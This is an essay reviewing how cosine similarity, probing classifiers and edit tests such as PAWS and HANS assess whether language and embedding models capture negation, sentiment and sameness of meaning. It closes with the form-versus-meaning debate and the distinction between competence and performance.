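An edit test directly tests only the claim about the score. Its result depends on the model, the pooling rule that combines the model's token vectors into one embedding (for example by averaging them), the comparison function and, where the test needs a verdict, the threshold. The same model can therefore get a different result when another part changes. On scrambled sentence pairs from PAWS, Deng got an AUROC of 0.56 from Qwen2.5-7B by comparing one vector per sentence, and 0.71 by matching each token with its closest counterpart in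 the other sentence.

### What a failure can mean

A similarity measure can fail a negation test even when the underlying embedding encodes the negation. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding of length 1 is +0.1 for a plain sentence and −0.1 for its negation, and the other coordinates are identical. The cosine between the two is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, but a classifier that checks the sign of that coordinate can tell them apart. If a paraphrase keeps the +0.1 but its other coordinates shift until its cosine with the plain sentence is 0.90, the measure fails the triplet because it scores the negation as more similar than the paraphrase.

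Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, found something similar for sentiment in eleven embedding models released between 2021 and 2026. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, could tell positive from negative film-review sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet pairs with the same sentiment had an average cosine only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than pairs with opposite sentiments. In the four models for which Moghadasi gives the figure, the direction separating the two sentiments accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variance in the embeddings, too little to have much effect on a cosine that sums over every coordinate.

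Moghadasi argues that embedding models miss differences in sentiment because they learn from pairs of texts on the same topic, such as a title and its article. By that standard, "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" match almost perfectly. The evidence comes from a model that can run in a retrieval mode or a classification mode. Switching to classification raised its score for ranking sentences of the same sentiment above others from 63.2 to 73.8, where a random order would score about 50. A small network trained on 4,000 labelled sentences raised the score to 85.1. Moghadasi acknowledges that switching modes in one model can't isolate the effect of training.

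The small cosine gaps are weak evidence that cosine ignores sentiment. For E5-large the gap was 0.023 for film sentiment and 0.020 for the topic of news articles. If a gap that small meant that cosine ignores sentiment, it would also mean that cosine ignores topic, which these models are supposed to capture. The ranking scores are better evidence, and they show that cosine responds weakly to sentiment in most of the models.

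### What the classifier itself learns

A classifier trained on embeddings, called a probe, can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Moghadasi compared the classifiers for a wider set of properties with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but did not test them on scrambled labels. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the code study, included that control in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They had three chat models play 30 invented characters in long conversations, recorded the models' internal activations just before each reply, and used these to try to identify the character. The table gives the AUROC.

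| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| The same, using 10 directions taken from the classifier | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| The same, using the 10 directions with most variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Classifier with shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Cosine does much better when restricted to the directions that matter for the task, which supports the view that the comparison function hides information present in the vectors. The gap between the classifier and cosine depends on the property, though. On single sentences sorted into five grades of sentiment, the classifier led by only 0.03 to 0.09. Moghadasi's larger gap may come from using embedding models instead of chat models, or from averaging over all pairs, whereas Sun and colleagues used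 only near neighbours. Neither study tested negation or used controlled edits.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a shuffled control, in which the researcher shuffles the training labels and leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. If accuracy stays above chance, it must come from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure. Accuracy at chance rules those out, but the classifier may still be relying on the wording. The paper therefore adds a lexical control, a classifier trained only on short letter sequences from the text. A lexical control would also have been useful in the study of invented characters, where the same characters and topics occur in the training and test conversations.

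*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to separate plain from negated image captions. A classifier can do this by detecting "not", so success shows that the embedding registers a negative word, but not that it records what the word applies to.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a stricter control for classifiers that label individual words. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so a classifier can reproduce the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear classifier reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy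 on the control shows that it could have memorised nearly all the labels in the real task too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control gives it one fixed label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control has still proved useful in practice. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), classifiers seemed to read the colour of objects from the activations of six models, with hit rates of at least 0.82, but control classifiers did as well or better on all six.

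### When a classifier fails too

For scrambled sentences, the comparison function can't take all the blame. Deng gave a linear classifier the separate vectors of both sentences side by side, and it stayed near chance on nearly every model. Deng treats this as strong evidence that the vectors don't carry sameness of meaning, but the classifier could not have succeeded anyway. It computes f(x) + g(y), one contribution from each sentence. Suppose each vector perfectly records the order of the roles as + or −, and two sentences match when their signs agree. The classifier then needs

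f(+) + g(+) and f(−) + g(−) above the threshold

f(+) + g(−) and f(−) + g(+) below it

The two sums that should be high add up to the same total as the two that should be low, so no choice of f and g works.

Two of Deng's other tests avoid this problem. A classifier that was given the products and differences of the two vectors, and so could detect agreement, reached only 0.51 to 0.64. A small network that could compare all the token vectors, computed separately for each sentence, stayed between 0.46 and 0.58 with up to 20,000 training pairs. With 49,000 it reached about 0.7 on four models and 0.87 on a fifth. The classifier that used activations from processing both sentences together needed about 1,200 pairs to reach 0.90. Whether an embedding counts as containing a piece of information therefore depends on how powerful the classifier is and how many training examples it gets.

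### Whether the model uses the information

A classifier can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use to produce its output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the effect. Ait Hou and Hwa looked in GPT-2 for neurons that respond differently to two senses of a word, such as the two kinds of "bank". A classifier identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from these neurons and 41.9% from neurons that respond alike to both senses. The 91.1% is partly a result of how they chose the neurons, since they had selected them for that difference.

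They then replaced the activations of each group with their average values and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Doing this to the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. The neurons for the other sense had a much smaller effect, raising perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with their own sense and lowering it by 0.10 on the others. Random neurons changed perplexity by up to 0.64, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than noise.

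A model may not use information that can be read from its activations, and it may use information that can't be. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a medical model's failures into types using two sets of directions in its activations. The two sets were quite different but almost equally accurate (51.2% and 51.5%), so accuracy alone can't identify the direction the model relies on. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, by contrast, adding a vector to the activations made most models perform the colour task, although no classifier could detect information about the task in those activations.

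### HANS and passing for the wrong reason

A model that passes an edit test may only have learned the form of the edit. The classic case comes from natural language inference (NLI), where McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models judge entailment by shared wording. Their paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS, a test built around three shortcuts.

| Shortcut: accept the second sentence if it… | Case where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
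|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| is a complete clause or phrase of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tests whether natural language inference models rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words. It uses 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer on half of them. Four models trained on the MNLI dataset were almost always correct on that half. On the other half, where guessing would score 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. The training data explains much of this, since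 2,158 pairs in MNLI support the shared-word shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

Adding 30,000 examples built like HANS to the training data mostly fixed the failures. McCoy and colleagues left some types of sentence out of training to see whether the models had learned more than the templates. BERT handled some of these well, such as those opening with an adverb like "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail their active form, probably because its training still included many passives paired with sentences they don't entail. It seems to have learned to answer "no" to passives, so it would have passed on HANS-style pairs by recognising the edit.

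Smaller models trained on MNLI still behave this way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT gets 52.4% on HANS overall but 9.5% on overlapping pairs without entailment. The best repair raised that to 54.3%, but results varied widely between training runs. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. None of these figures are for current large language models.

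### Edits built like the training data

In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) measured how much embedding models gain from familiarity with how a test was built. In their benchmark, a model must find a reworded version of a mathematics problem, and a language model wrote all the rewordings from one prompt. They trained three copies of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on 6,145 rows each. One learned from pairs that a different company's language model wrote using the benchmark's own prompt, another from pairs that algebra software had proved equivalent, and the third from rewordings written with an unrelated prompt. The table shows how often the right problem ranked first, in percent.

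| Test | Untrained | Algebra software | Unrelated prompt | Benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy level | 8.3 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Same problem printed in two languages | 84.7 | 56.5 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Same problem reprinted in one language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 46.3 |

Training on the benchmark's recipe beat training on proven equivalents by 45 points on the benchmark and by 10 on problems that people had printed in two languages. The untrained model beat all three trained copies on both these problems and problems reprinted in one language. Training on English alone could partly explain the drop across languages, but not the drop on reprints in one language. Leaked test items account for only about one point of the 45, so filtering them out would have left nearly all of the gain. Familiarity with how test items are made may also explain some of the success of NLI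 models on edited legal sentences.

Language models show mixed results on changes they are less used to. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) changed the instructions for programming tasks given to six leading models of the time. With 90% of the words deleted, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests, which suggests that the models recalled a known exercise from its function name. When one changed word or unit altered the task, fewer than half of the models adapted. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the stronger models among the four tested coped well with changes in surface wording, but all four did badly with conflicting instructions and impossible premises.

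Testing only one variant of each item can also make a model look better than it is. *MERGE* (2025) replaced single words in NLI items without changing the answer, and found that models did well on individual variants but worse when they had to get more than about half of an item's variants right. Some drop is inevitable under a strict rule, since a model with a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent variants gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

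Other results point to a more general ability. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that training on named types of paraphrase also improved paraphrase detection on tasks without those types. Deng applied classifiers trained on joint readings of scrambled English pairs, unchanged, to Chinese pairs, where they reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. On ordinary NLI pairs, they scored entailed sentences highest on average, neutral ones lower and contradictory ones lower still, although their training labels were only "same" or "different". But they scored scrambled sentences even lower than contradictions, which suggests that they remained especially sensitive to the edit they had trained on. On the MRPC paraphrase collection, their AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.61.

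### Form and meaning

Whether a model that passed all of these tests would understand the sentences depends on what meaning is. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Because such a system is trained only on form, they conclude that it cannot learn meaning even in principle. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two stranded islanders, learns to predict their messages and takes the place of one of them. It can keep up the small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks for help, it cannot give useful help because it has never connected the words with things.

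If understanding requires connecting language to the world or to a speaker's purpose, a perfect score on an edit test proves little. The test checks relations between sentences, such as whether two of them say the same thing, and a system could get these right without making any such connection. A common reply draws on conceptual role semantics, a family of philosophical theories on which a word's meaning lies at least partly in its relations to other words and the inferences it supports. If these theories are right, a model that reliably tracks sameness of meaning, contradiction and entailment has already acquired part of the meaning. The two sides can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model understands.

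It is also unclear whether the argument applies to embedding models and chat models. Embedding models learn from pairs that people or rules have marked as belonging together, and developers usually train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, so neither is trained only to predict strings. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that the ratings are also about text. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a 2018 Twitter discussion and notes that the dispute has caused "outright confusion" as well as debate.

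Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, survey the arguments on both sides but don't define understanding. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they conclude that the field needs to distinguish modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's. *Understanding Understanding* proposes judging a system's understanding of a subject by its answers and explanations for a chosen set of questions. By that standard, an edit test would cover a narrow set of questions and require no explanations.

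### Competence and performance

People also fail tests of things they understand when they are tired or misread the instructions. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have separated competence from performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* describes competence as roughly what one can do under favourable conditions, and performance as what one does when unrelated factors interfere. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that a test given to people in one way and to machines in another may not reveal what either can do.

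Edit tests suggest that some models, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, may have competence that their answers don't show. Deng's classifier, which used these two models' activations, was much more accurate about scrambled sentences than the models' own answers. But the classifier was trained on labelled PAWS pairs, so some of the competence may come from that training. When trained on Quora questions instead, it did only about as well on PAWS as the best simple token matching did without any joint reading (0.71). This weakens the case for hidden competence in these two models.

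McCoy and colleagues make a similar argument about BERT. Other work had shown that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, so it could probably distinguish subjects from objects but had not learned from MNLI to use that distinction for inference.

The distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure unless the excuse can be tested. Someone who blames the prompt should change it and show that the failure disappears. The failure in a legal judge's scores partly disappeared when a bare instruction replaced the rubric. Success needs the same scrutiny, because the model trained on the benchmark's recipe performed well without a matching competence.

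### Results that would count for each side

These patterns would favour one reading or the other, provided that tests with a blind baseline have already found no artefact that gives the answer away.

| Pattern of results | What it favours | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases score high and reversals low for the same anchors, at equal overlap | The score tracks meaning | The model knows these kinds of edit |
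| The same holds for edit types, generators and languages absent from training | A general ability | A shortcut that the old and new edits share |
| Near 100% where a shortcut gives the right answer, near 0% where it doesn't | Reliance on the shortcut | A prompt or label scheme that forces one answer |
| The failure vanishes with another prompt or comparison function | Competence hidden by the test | The new method supplies the ability itself |
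| Model and people make the same errors | Hard or badly labelled items | The same shortcut in both |

The comparison researchers most often leave out is with people's errors on the same items. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%, so the items are harder than ordinary NLI. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), while the models were almost perfect when it was entailment and very poor when it was not. A model with 76% overall accuracy could have either pattern, so that figure alone can't show whether it makes the same kinds of errors as people.

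Comparing errors item by item gives more detail. If a model and a group of people each get 20% of the items wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4% of items. If both were wrong on 15%, they would be making errors on mostly the same items. Some sentences mislead people. Asked about "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some readers say that Jerry played the violin.

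Errors that several models share can also be a sign of bad labels. On a set of Quora questions, the classifiers Deng fitted to six models all contradicted the published label for 18 pairs, 57 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. All the classifiers were confident on six of these pairs. Someone would have to reread the pairs before counting them as model errors.
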